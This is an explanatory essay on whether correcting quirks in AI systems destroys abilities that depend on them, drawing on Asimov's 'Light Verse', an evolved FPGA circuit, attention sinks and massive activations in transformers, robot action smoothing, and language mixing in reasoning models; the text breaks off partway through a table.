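# Does correcting an AI system's quirks destroy the abilities that depended on them?

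## What it means for an ability to depend on a quirk

Developers often change a trained AI system to remove an odd or unwanted trait, and sometimes the system also loses an ability. Isaac Asimov wrote about such a case in "Light Verse", a short story published in *The Saturday Evening Post* in 1973. Avis Lardner, a rich widow, is famous for her light-sculptures, which look like solid light. She shows a new one at every party and never sells any. She also keeps a household of faulty robots and will not let the manufacturer adjust them, though the repairs would be free. TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, quotes her as saying, "Any minor eccentricities must be borne with."

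One of the robots, Max, can barely manage his household duties. John Semper Travis, chief engineer at the company that builds the robots, comes to a party hoping to learn from Mrs Lardner. He believes that equations could describe light-sculpture and has written a book on the subject, but he has never found the equations. He notices a fault in Max and, as a kindness, fixes it without asking. Mrs Lardner then tells him that Max made the sculptures and that the fault allowed him to make them. She kills Travis with a jewelled knife, and he does not defend himself. As Asimov Reviews points out, he has just destroyed his own hope of achieving his life's ambition.

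Asimov returned to the idea in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), whose hero, a household robot named Andrew, turns out to carve wood beautifully. Gunn (2023), in *The Bicentennial Man by Isaac Asimov*, attributes the talent to "an accidental arrangement of positronic brain pathways". Positronic brains are the fictional hardware inside Asimov's robots. Nobody repairs Andrew, but the manufacturer redesigns its later robots so that none can be like him.

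The plot of "Light Verse" rests on three assumptions. Max could make the sculptures only because of the fault, so even a more skilful repair would have ended them. Nobody could undo the repair. And Travis never asked what the fault did, because he judged Max as a servant, and by that standard there was nothing to lose. The second assumption is the easiest to drop for software, because a developer who has kept a copy of the old version can go back to it or run it alongside the new one. Travis's failure to ask is easier to repeat, since a developer who sets out to remove a trait will naturally test whether it has gone and may test little else. The hard question is whether the ability needed the fault, and stating it precisely takes some definitions.

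### Quirks, abilities and corrections

A quirk is a stable, idiosyncratic trait of a system that its makers did not intend or no longer want. A chatbot that opens half its replies with "Certainly" has a quirk, but a single answer in rhyme doesn't count because it isn't a stable trait. A trait that the makers once promoted can become a quirk if they stop wanting it.

A correction is any change a developer makes to remove a quirk. It may alter the model itself, its training data, its instructions or the software around it. A side effect is any change the correction causes in something other than the targeted quirk, and some side effects are welcome.

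Ability needs more care. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observe that the testing of models' capabilities was fast becoming a field of its own, with regulators and government grants behind it, although the idea of a model having a capability had received little scrutiny. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a working definition. Take a range of questions that call for the capability and a range of prompts, meaning ways of putting those questions to the model. Score the model's answers and average the scores. In symbols, with q for a question, p for a prompt and m for the score, the model has the capability if

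E[m(q, p)] ≥ τ

where E is the average and τ is a baseline. The average has to stay clearly above the baseline, and it has to hold up when somebody rewords the questions or prompts slightly.

That average depends heavily on which prompts are included. If a model fails when the prompts are curt but succeeds when they ask for careful work, it is reasonable to say that it can do the task. It therefore makes more sense to define an ability as something valued that the system can do, and to measure it by the system's best performance under suitable conditions. Max's ability, for example, is what he can do at a light-console with time to work, regardless of how he lays a table.

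According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a single failed test item is not enough to diagnose a problem with a model, because the model may have failed by chance, the question may have been ambiguous, or the marking software may have misread the answer. The paper's remedy is to group test items that share similar conditions into "capability slices" and look for a consistent pattern across a slice. A claim that a correction destroyed an ability needs at least this much evidence about the system both before and after the correction.

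### How a language model comes by its traits

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, called neurons, with connections of varying strength between them. The strengths of these connections are the network's weights, which training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a long series of small changes in which an algorithm strengthens or weakens connections when the model makes mistakes, so that it does better. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a particular input, so they differ from one question to the next even though the weights stay the same. A developer can therefore change a model lastingly through its weights, or interfere with its activations during a single run.

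Most of the training happens in a first stage called pretraining. Over weeks or months, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, from which a language model learns to predict how a piece of text continues. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that the resulting base model can serve as a rudimentary assistant if it is given a document written as a conversation between a user and an assistant and fills in the assistant's replies. The assistant's manner comes from the people and fictional characters in the training text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call such a simulated character a persona and argue that later training draws out and refines one particular persona. Anthropic presents this as a theory, and is less sure how complete it is or whether it will still hold as the later stages of training grow.

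Those later stages are called post-training. One method, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical images or well-written replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs that are scored, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In mathematics or programming, software can often compute the score by checking the answer. Tone and helpfulness can't be checked this way, so developers use preference training, which moves the model towards answers that get higher ratings from people or from a second model built to predict people's ratings. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually alternate between training with these methods and testing the model until the results satisfy them.

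Some of this work aims directly at personality. Interconnects' *Character training* quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude 3 was its first model to receive "character training", which was meant to give it traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* shows that the practice uses ordinary techniques with a narrower target. One of its examples is removing stock phrases like "Certainly" from the training data, so the methods that add traits to a model can also remove quirks. The lecture adds that the public literature had hardly explored the practice as of mid-2026.

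Unlike all of these, unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour from a trained model while keeping the rest.

None of these methods works on a trait directly. Anthropic describes AI assistants as "grown" rather than programmed, and there is no line of code an engineer could delete to stop a model saying "Certainly". The developer supplies examples or scores, and the algorithm changes whichever weights bring the model's output closer to the examples or raise its scores. Other behaviour may rely on the same weights. An added instruction or an output filter doesn't change the weights, so it can help show what a quirk was doing, even when it is a poor permanent fix.

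### Four explanations of a loss

Suppose a firm uses a language model to add up invoices, and the model has a quirk of printing a long row of dots before it gives a total. After customers complain, the firm fine-tunes the model on a few hundred replies without the dots. The model stops printing them, but it also starts to get totals wrong.

The firm should first check whether there is a loss. Its marking software may have looked for the total after the last dot and may now be reading the wrong number. If the software is fine and the errors persist across many invoices and many wordings of the request, four quite different things may have happened.

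It may be a case of **dependence**, in which the ability uses the quirk itself. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the model could be using the dots as a tally. The firm can test this by removing only the quirk. It can go back to the old version, leave the weights unchanged, and have a small program strip out each dot before the model reads it back in. If the totals then go wrong, the ability depended at least partly on the dots.

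*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) contains a formal method that fits this case well, although its subject is how tasks depend on other tasks and not on quirks. ("MLLMs" are multimodal large language models, which handle images as well as text.) The method starts from a map of each task's prerequisites. The experimenter then puts the prerequisites into a chosen state and measures how the model does:

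Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

Here X = 1 means the model succeeds at task X, A is the state of the prerequisites, and "do" means the experimenter sets A to a rather than waiting for that state to occur. The formula gives the model's natural capability with no interference, its intrinsic capability with correct prerequisites supplied, and its resilience capability with corrupted ones.

For the invoices, this means letting the model write its own dots, then giving it a correct row, then a row with the wrong number of dots. If the totals go wrong in a way that matches the wrong row, the model is using the dots to keep count. The paper also allows for false prerequisites that still help. The counterpart here would be a model that adds correctly after any row of dots, right or wrong, and fails only without one. Such a model would also depend on its quirk, but perhaps only for the extra computation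 steps the dots allow, and a less ugly filler might work just as well.

The quirk and the ability may instead have **shared parts**, meaning that both rely on the same weights or the same internal features (patterns the network learned to represent during training). Suppose one feature tracks quantities and drives both the addition and the printing of dots, but the dots play no part in the addition. Stripping the dots from the old version's output then does no harm, which counts against dependence. But fine-tuning that removes the dots by weakening the feature will also weaken the addition. The firm would expect the totals to get worse roughly in step with the disappearance of the dots, and would expect the same amount of training on something unrelated, such as polite greetings, to leave the totals unchanged. The addition may be easier to preserve than under dependence, because a more precise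 correction might cut the link between the feature and the dots and leave the addition intact.

In **collateral damage**, the quirk and the ability are unconnected, but a blunt correction harms both. Perhaps the tidy replies were all short and chatty, with no arithmetic, and the firm trained on them for far too long. To check, the firm can train the old version just as hard on similar chatty replies that keep the dots. If the totals get worse by as much as before, removing the dots did not cause the harm. The firm can also try a lighter correction. If that removes the dots and leaves the totals intact, it settles the practical question, even if it doesn't show what was happening inside the network.

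Finally, in **suppression**, the system keeps the ability but no longer shows it. The tidy replies may have trained the model to answer at once, so it guesses instead of working through the invoice. If the firm asks the corrected model to go line by line and it gets the totals right again without any dots, the correction didn't destroy the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* makes the same distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. (Steering means pushing the activations in a chosen way while the model runs.) A single prompt that restores the totals shows that the ability is still there, but even a hundred failed prompts don't show that it is gone, because an untried one might work.

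These explanations can also combine. If a prompt brings back the dots and the correct totals together, but no prompt brings back the totals alone, then the ability most likely depends on the quirk, and the fine-tuning suppressed the quirk without removing it. Or half of the new errors might come from a missing tally and half from careless training, in which case a gentler correction would recover only some of the loss.

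As soon as Mrs Lardner hears about the repair, she is certain that Max's ability to sculpt depended on the fault. She is right, because Asimov wrote the story that way. But an outsider who knew only that Max sculpted before the repair and not after it could not tell whether the ability had depended on the fault. Travis might have disturbed something next to the fault, done the repair clumsily, or left Max with a talent that he no longer used unprompted.

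A correction can also leave the ability intact or even improve it. The invoice model might add just as well without its dots, or better if it had sometimes miscounted them and carried the mistake into the total. This fifth outcome makes a poor short story, and it is probably reported less often in the technical literature too, since a developer who removes a quirk and finds everything else in order has nothing to investigate. A collection of striking losses therefore gives little idea of how often corrections cause them, because estimating that also requires counting the corrections that went well.

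## Quirks that do necessary work in circuits and networks

Researchers have tested whether abilities depend on quirks in a computer chip and in neural networks, because they can change one component at a time in both. The evidence from robots is less direct.

### An evolved circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit designed by an evolutionary algorithm instead of an engineer. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used the algorithm to configure a 10-by-10-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can rewrite. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its four neighbours.

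The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle lasts a millisecond for the 1 kHz tone and a tenth of a millisecond for the 10 kHz tone. The cells therefore had to measure intervals far longer than their own reaction times.

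The algorithm began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The rest of that generation was 49 offspring, averaging 2.7 random changes each, of parents chosen with a preference for high scores. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

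Thompson then looked for the cells that affected the circuit's performance. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and tried another. Only 32 of the 100 cells contributed. Some of these had no wired path to the output, so according to the circuit diagram they could not affect it. Yet fixing one of the unconnected cells in the top left corner produced stray pulses or a short delay in switching. Fixing one at the bottom right severely damaged performance, although no other cell used its output.

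Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their immediate neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. Later analysis found that the cells all lay on or beside the paths of timing-critical signals, and that changing the delays on those paths in a simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the cells. The core of the timing mechanism remained unexplained. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips could do the task.

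The circuit clearly depended on stray influences between unconnected cells, which are a fault by the standards of digital design. Switching off the seemingly idle cells would have damaged the circuit, and copying only its logic would have produced one that didn't work.

The dependence also made the circuit sensitive to temperature. During the evolution the chip stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time.

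He also moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model, because it had adapted to the particular piece of silicon on which it evolved.

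Thompson proposed avoiding the problem by testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would then score badly. He thought this approach was promising but not certain to work. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated the original experiment on newer hardware and again produced a circuit that could distinguish tones, so the result was not unique to the 1990s chip.

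### Attention sinks

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that has an oddity of its own. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of activations for each token. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. For the token it is processing, a head gives a score to that token and to every earlier one. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

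wᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(x_N))

Here xᵢ is the score of token i, wᵢ is its weight, and N is the number of tokens. The head's output is a weighted average of the information it takes from the tokens.

The weights always add up to 1, and none can be exactly zero, which is a problem when no token is relevant. With ten tokens and equal scores, each gets 10 per cent of the weight, and the head passes on a blend of irrelevant information. But if the first token scores 5 points higher than the others, it gets about 94 per cent. As long as the head takes much the same information from the first token every time, very little irrelevant material gets through.

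*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in several families of language model and names the favoured tokens attention sinks. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, the attention heads in all but the first two layers put heavy weight on the opening token, regardless of its meaning. Xiao and colleagues argue that opening tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them.

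The sinks matter when a developer tries to save memory in a long conversation by keeping the model's records of only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues tested this by measuring perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

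The researchers replaced the first four tokens with line breaks to test whether the content of the opening words mattered. Perplexity rose only to 5.60, so the content made little difference. The model needed tokens in those positions to absorb spare attention.

Other models relied less on their sinks. Without its opening tokens, Falcon-7B's perplexity rose from 12.12 to 17.90, a clear loss but far from a collapse. A developer who had tested only Falcon would have badly underestimated the danger for Llama.

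Xiao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, one of them with a placeholder token at the start of every training text. With only the placeholder and recent tokens in memory, this model reached a perplexity of 18.01. An ordinary model needed at least two opening tokens to do about as well. But removing the placeholder raised perplexity to 1,235, while the ordinary model without its opening tokens reached only 27.87. Training with the placeholder let a single token serve as the sink, but it also made the network depend much more on that token.

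*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports the explanation with a proof. Softmax attention has to form a sink in one kind of task, where the model must respond only when a trigger appears. Attention based on ReLU, a function that can return exactly zero, can do the same task without one. The proof does not cover everything a language model does, but it identifies softmax as the reason the sink is needed.

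A quirk such as an attention sink can be vital in one network but have little measurable effect in another. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports experiments that removed sinks from image-generating transformers as they ran, while keeping the prompt and the random starting point the same. Across 553 prompts, a score for how well the image matched the prompt changed by no more than about 0.001 on average. The paper limits its conclusion that sinks are unnecessary to the qualities it measured.

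### Massive activations

Many attention sinks occur alongside a few extremely large activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted about 40,000 activations in one layer of LLaMA2-7B as it processed a short sentence. At most four were massive. The largest was about 2,000, while the median was about 0.2. The massive activations appeared on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They emerged suddenly in the second layer and stayed almost constant until near the end of the network.

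Engineers often store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and these few numbers make that harder because they are so much larger than the rest. A developer might well want to correct this quirk.

Gigantic activations are connected to sinks through normalisation, which rescales every token's activations to a standard overall size before each attention layer. If a token has two gigantic activations, rescaling shrinks all its others almost to nothing, leaving a pattern that is nearly the same whatever the text is about. Attention heads can give this pattern a high score and take nearly the same information from it each time, which in effect adds a constant to their output.

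Sun and colleagues tested this account by changing the massive activations in the layer where they first appeared, then letting the rest of the computation run as usual. They set the activations either to zero or to their average values over 100 other texts. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
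|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four activations reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. Zeroing the same number of activations of ordinary size did not reduce performance, so the damage depended on which activations were zeroed.

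The bottom row of the table shows what the network used them for. A massive activation can be written as

a = m + d

where m is its average over many texts and d is its departure from that average on the text at hand. Setting the activation to its average removes d and keeps m. Setting it to zero removes both. Since removing d alone did almost no harm, the collapse must have come from losing m. If the massive activations had carried information about the particular text, that information would have been in d, and averaging would have hurt performance. The network needed a constant and made no measurable use of the variation around it.

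Thompson's circuit gave the opposite result. Holding an unconnected cell at a constant value caused the damage, so a constant could not replace that cell.

If an ability collapses when a developer deletes a part, the part was doing something necessary, but something else might be able to do it equally well. The average-value test can't show whether the network needs such extreme values, because the average is also enormous. To find out, a developer has to supply the constant in another way.

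Sun and colleagues did this with GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. They trained one version in which every attention head had an extra set of adjustable numbers that could serve as the constant. This version performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. The researchers only had the resources to test the change on a small model, so the result on its own is weak evidence about large ones.

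Sun and colleagues found similar behaviour in some vision models. In CLIP, zeroing the two largest massive activations significantly reduced accuracy at recognising images, while setting them to their averages made almost no difference. Another vision model, DINOv2, has a version with extra tokens called registers, and in the largest model of this version the massive activations appeared in only one register. Registers were originally thought to collect information about the whole image. But when Sun and colleagues fixed all the registers at their averages throughout the largest model, its accuracy stayed at 87.0 per cent, which suggests that the registers were supplying a constant there too.

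Massive activations and sinks usually appear together because of common design choices, but they don't have to. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that changing how a network normalises its activations can suppress the massive ones and leave the sinks in place. They could also suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. In their account, sinks adjust how much different heads contribute and push some heads towards nearby words, while massive activations act like extra fixed parameters.

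### Networks trained without sinks

If a sink exists because a head cannot switch itself off, a network with an off switch should not need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested such a switch, called a gate. The gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1:

Y′ = Y × σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the current token's activations, and W is a set of learned weights. The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whatever it was attending to.

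The researchers trained several versions of a model with 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly its weights) on 400 billion tokens. The next table compares the versions on three measures: the share of attention on the first token, the largest activation in each layer, averaged across layers, and perplexity.

| Version | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
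|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

With separate gates, the sink nearly vanished and the model predicted text slightly better. Its score rose from 58.8 to 60.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 52.9 to 55.3 on a set of school mathematics problems. The gates added about 200 million parameters, but ungated models with at least as many extra parameters did not improve nearly as much.

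The bottom row is the best evidence about what a sink does. In that version, the gate cannot go below 0.5, so it can never switch a head off, and the sink stayed almost as strong as before. We would expect this if the sink's function were to let a head do nothing.

The version with a shared gate kept much of its sink and still achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement in perplexity. Most of the benefit therefore came from something other than removing the sink, and Qiu and colleagues attribute part of it to the more complex calculations that a gate makes possible. Their results show that a model can do without a strong sink, but not that the sink had been holding the model back.

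Removing the sink may help with very long texts. On RULER, a test of how well models use long inputs, gated and ungated models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, the length for which the researchers had prepared them. The researchers then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by changing how they represent a token's position. The gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the ungated model's sink, learned under the old representation of position, adapted badly to the new one, but they acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation.

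*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that later work on gates and work replacing softmax with a function that can return zero point to the same conclusion. But it warns that the evidence from Qiu and colleagues extends only to 128,000 tokens and 15 billion parameters, and that newly deployed models differ from theirs in design and input length.

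These experiments show that a finished Llama model depends on its sinks and that simply removing them will ruin it, but that a network can learn to predict text just as well without strong sinks if it has another way to switch off its heads. However, Qiu and colleagues built in the gate before training, so a developer with a finished model would have to retrain it or find a way to supply the missing function.

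### Smoothing a robot's movements

Robots often jitter, which is a more visible quirk. Engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a policy, a function that takes a robot's current state and returns an action such as a set of motor speeds. These policies tend to change their commands rapidly back and forth, which can waste power.

Mysore and colleagues proposed a remedy called CAPS in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They first showed that the problem arises even in a one-dimensional simulation with no noise or complicated physics. The ideal policy was to return an action equal to the current state, but the trained policies tended to jump between extremes to reach the goal as fast as possible.

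CAPS adds two penalties to the training. *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023), which builds on the method, writes the new objective as

J_CAPS = J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S

J is the ordinary measure of success at the task. L_T grows when the action changes sharply from one moment to the next, and L_S grows when similar states lead to very different actions. The two λ values set the weight of each penalty. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the experiments on CAPS showed L_T had much more influence on smoothness than L_S.

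Mysore and colleagues report that the smoother policies performed as well as or better than the ordinary ones on every problem they tried. They also tested CAPS on a real four-propeller drone, where it made the control smoother and reduced power consumption. In these cases, the policies seem not to have needed the jitter.

CAPS penalises jitter during training, however, so it resembles Qiu's gates more than Thompson's test of fixing cells one by one. It shows that a policy can learn the task without jittering, but not whether a policy that already jitters has come to use the jitter. Suppose a robot's jitter happened to keep a sticky joint from seizing up. Filtering the jitter out of the finished robot's commands might make the joint stick. A new policy trained with CAPS might learn to push harder instead, and nobody would find out that the old one had depended on the jitter. Too large a penalty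 would also stop a robot from reacting quickly when the task required it.

No published experiment appears to show a real robot losing a valued skill because someone repaired a fault, as Max does in "Light Verse". Thompson's circuit comes closest. Holding a seemingly useless cell at a constant value made the circuit worse at the only task it could do, but Thompson could restore its performance by releasing the cell.

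## Reasoning that mixes languages or looks garbled

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Some of these models switch languages partway through. For example, a model asked a mathematics question in Chinese may start its working in Chinese, switch to English for a phrase or several paragraphs, and then switch back. Anyone checking the working has to read both languages. Developers have tried to train this quirk away, and researchers have measured how this affects accuracy on mathematics questions. They have tested it more closely than any other quirk in reasoning models.

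### Why the chain of thought drifts

Reasoning models usually learn through reinforcement learning in which software checks only the final answer. In one popular algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and four attempts out of eight are correct. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so Aᵢ is 1 for each correct attempt and −1 for each wrong one. The algorithm then makes the whole text of the correct attempts more likely, because the reward doesn't show which words led to the answer. A stray Chinese phrase in a correct attempt written in English is reinforced as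 much as the step that solved the problem.

Language mixing can therefore spread because it helps, or because it happened to appear in attempts that succeeded for other reasons. Removing it should reduce accuracy only if it helps.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the stage of training at which models start mixing languages. They gave several related models Chinese translations of MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems at school and early university level. The base model switched language in 14.8 per cent of its answers. A version fine-tuned on written examples and human preferences switched in 8.8 per cent, presumably because people prefer to read one language at a time. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model also trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, switched in 77.4 per cent, but almost never did so when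 the question was in English.

Li and colleagues also tracked a small model through its reinforcement learning. The share of its answers that mixed languages rose from 25 per cent at the start to 73 per cent after 800 steps and 100 per cent by step 1,800. At every checkpoint up to step 800, the mixed answers scored higher on average than the single-language ones, as we would expect if mixing spread because it helped. At step 1,200 the single-language answers scored slightly higher, yet mixing kept spreading. That reversal may be chance, since the reported percentages would fit a sample of only 64 answers per checkpoint, with nine in a single language at step 1,200. The researchers call their claim about reinforcement learning preliminary because the models they compared also differed in other parts of their training.

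Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make it use a single language, which may not be the user's. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two models this way on questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. Afterwards, both models had switched to English, and none of their responses stayed in the language of the question. In a similar experiment in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a model that was free to choose its language initially answered Thai questions in Chinese 59 per cent of the time and in Thai the rest. After three passes through the training data, it used English for 99.7 per cent of them, although the reward did not mention English.

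### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

The best-known attempt to correct the quirk comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an experimental model, R1-Zero, whose chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. When they trained its successor, R1, they added a second reward:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

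To make the model's reasoning readable, the developers rewarded it for the proportion of words in the user's language. For example, reasoning with 900 of its 1,000 words in that language scored 0.9. They added this score to the reward for a correct answer, so the model could gain by answering correctly, keeping to the user's language, or both. When they compared results with and without the language reward, they found that it slightly reduced performance, and they accepted the loss.

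A slight loss of this kind could have several explanations. The model may have depended on the other language for certain steps. But adding a second reward also changes which attempts the algorithm encourages. A wrong answer written entirely in Chinese now gets some reward, and a correct answer with some English in it gets less than the full reward. This might make training less effective even if mixing languages had never helped the model, and the loss would then be a side effect of the new reward.

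It is also unclear how much language mixing the reward removed. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found that R1 still mixed languages, especially on French and Hindi puzzles. Li and colleagues found mixing in 27.1 per cent of R1's answers to Chinese questions, compared with 10.9 per cent of R1-Zero's, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may arise because they generated text by always taking the most likely next token.

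### Blocking the switches in a finished model

Wang, Lange and colleagues showed that models mix languages more as questions get harder, so mixed answers could be wrong more often than unmixed ones even if the mixing helped. A fair test therefore has to change the language while keeping the question the same.

Li and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview through constrained decoding. Before a language model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The researchers blocked all English tokens except mathematical notation, so the model had to continue in Chinese with its weights unchanged. This is close to the test proposed earlier for the invoice model's dots.

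The model solved 90.6 per cent of the Chinese MATH500 problems when it was free to mix languages. Restricting it to Chinese lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, a drop very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0017).

The model's answers suggest how English might have helped. The model often used an English technical term, such as "polynomial long division", in a Chinese sentence. It also wrote "undefined" for the result of dividing by zero. That word takes one token and has a precise mathematical meaning, whereas the usual Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and can also mean "meaningless" or "not yet defined". Other switches to English look less useful. The model sometimes wrote "Final Answer" at the end of its working in Chinese, perhaps because its training examples did. When it was stuck, it sometimes switched entirely to English, but often still failed to solve the problem.

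Switching to English helped the model on MATH500, but on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, it did better when it had to stay in Chinese than when it could mix languages. Li and colleagues point out that questions like these appear mostly in Chinese in the training data, and that the model was already better at them in Chinese (87.7 per cent correct, against 84.3 per cent for the same questions in English).

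The researchers acknowledge that banning tokens may itself reduce performance. A model about to write "undefined" has to finish the sentence another way, and it may do so badly. This could account for some of the loss on MATH500. But the same ban improved results on Gaokao Cloze, so the interference can't be very harmful in general.

The researchers tested which language switches mattered by picking individual points in the model's answers and generating the rest twice, once switching language at that point and once not. A switch counted as beneficial if only the version with it reached the correct answer, and harmful if only the version without it did. They labelled 2,670 natural and forced switches on Gaokao Cloze. About 76 per cent made no difference, 14 per cent helped and 10 per cent did harm.

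They then trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the model's activations and predicts whether switching languages will help. While the model wrote, the probe could block a switch that looked harmful or force one that looked useful. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze. The Gaokao Cloze gain amounts to less than one extra question per test, because only a fifth of the 118 questions were held back for testing. Still, two-thirds of the probe's interventions on Gaokao Cloze pushed the model towards English, even though banning English had also improved the results. If the gain is real, English was useful on those questions too, but the model had been switching to it at the wrong moments.

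This is the best evidence that an ability of a finished reasoning model depends on mixing languages. The dependence varies with the task and is only partial, since the model kept most of its accuracy on MATH500 when it was banned from mixing languages. The evidence comes from one model, two languages and one subject.

### Mixing languages or reaching a better one

Mixing languages might help a model because two languages together work better than either alone, or because mixing lets it use the language it reasons best in. If the second explanation is correct, a developer could remove the mixing without weakening the model's reasoning by having it use its best language throughout.

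Wang, Lange and colleagues tested three smaller models derived from R1 on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. They controlled which script the models reasoned in, rather than which language, because tokens from different scripts don't overlap. The models could give the final answer in any script.

For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the models did worst when they had to reason in the script of the question, and much better when they had to reason in the Latin alphabet or Chinese characters. With Hindi questions, switching to Latin letters improved results by 44 to 115 per cent, depending on the model. Allowing both Latin and Chinese was no better than allowing only one of them, and adding the script of the question made the results worse.

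These models mixed languages when unrestricted, yet they did better when the researchers stopped them from using Hindi at all. This suggests that performance depended on reasoning in a language the models handled well, rather than on mixing itself, which gave only part of that benefit. The results for English, French and Chinese questions fit this account, because restricting the working to the question's own script reduced performance only slightly. The 5.6-point loss on MATH500 need not conflict with this, since the models were different and a puzzle about liars needs far fewer technical terms than an algebra problem.

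A more recent result suggests how large the effect can be. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty and told them to reason and answer in the language of the question. A 7-billion-parameter model derived from R1 mostly followed these instructions on the easiest problems but stopped following them at the next level. The table shows the results for three languages.

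| Language | Reasoning in the requested language, low difficulty | Same, medium difficulty | Accuracy, low difficulty | Accuracy, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |
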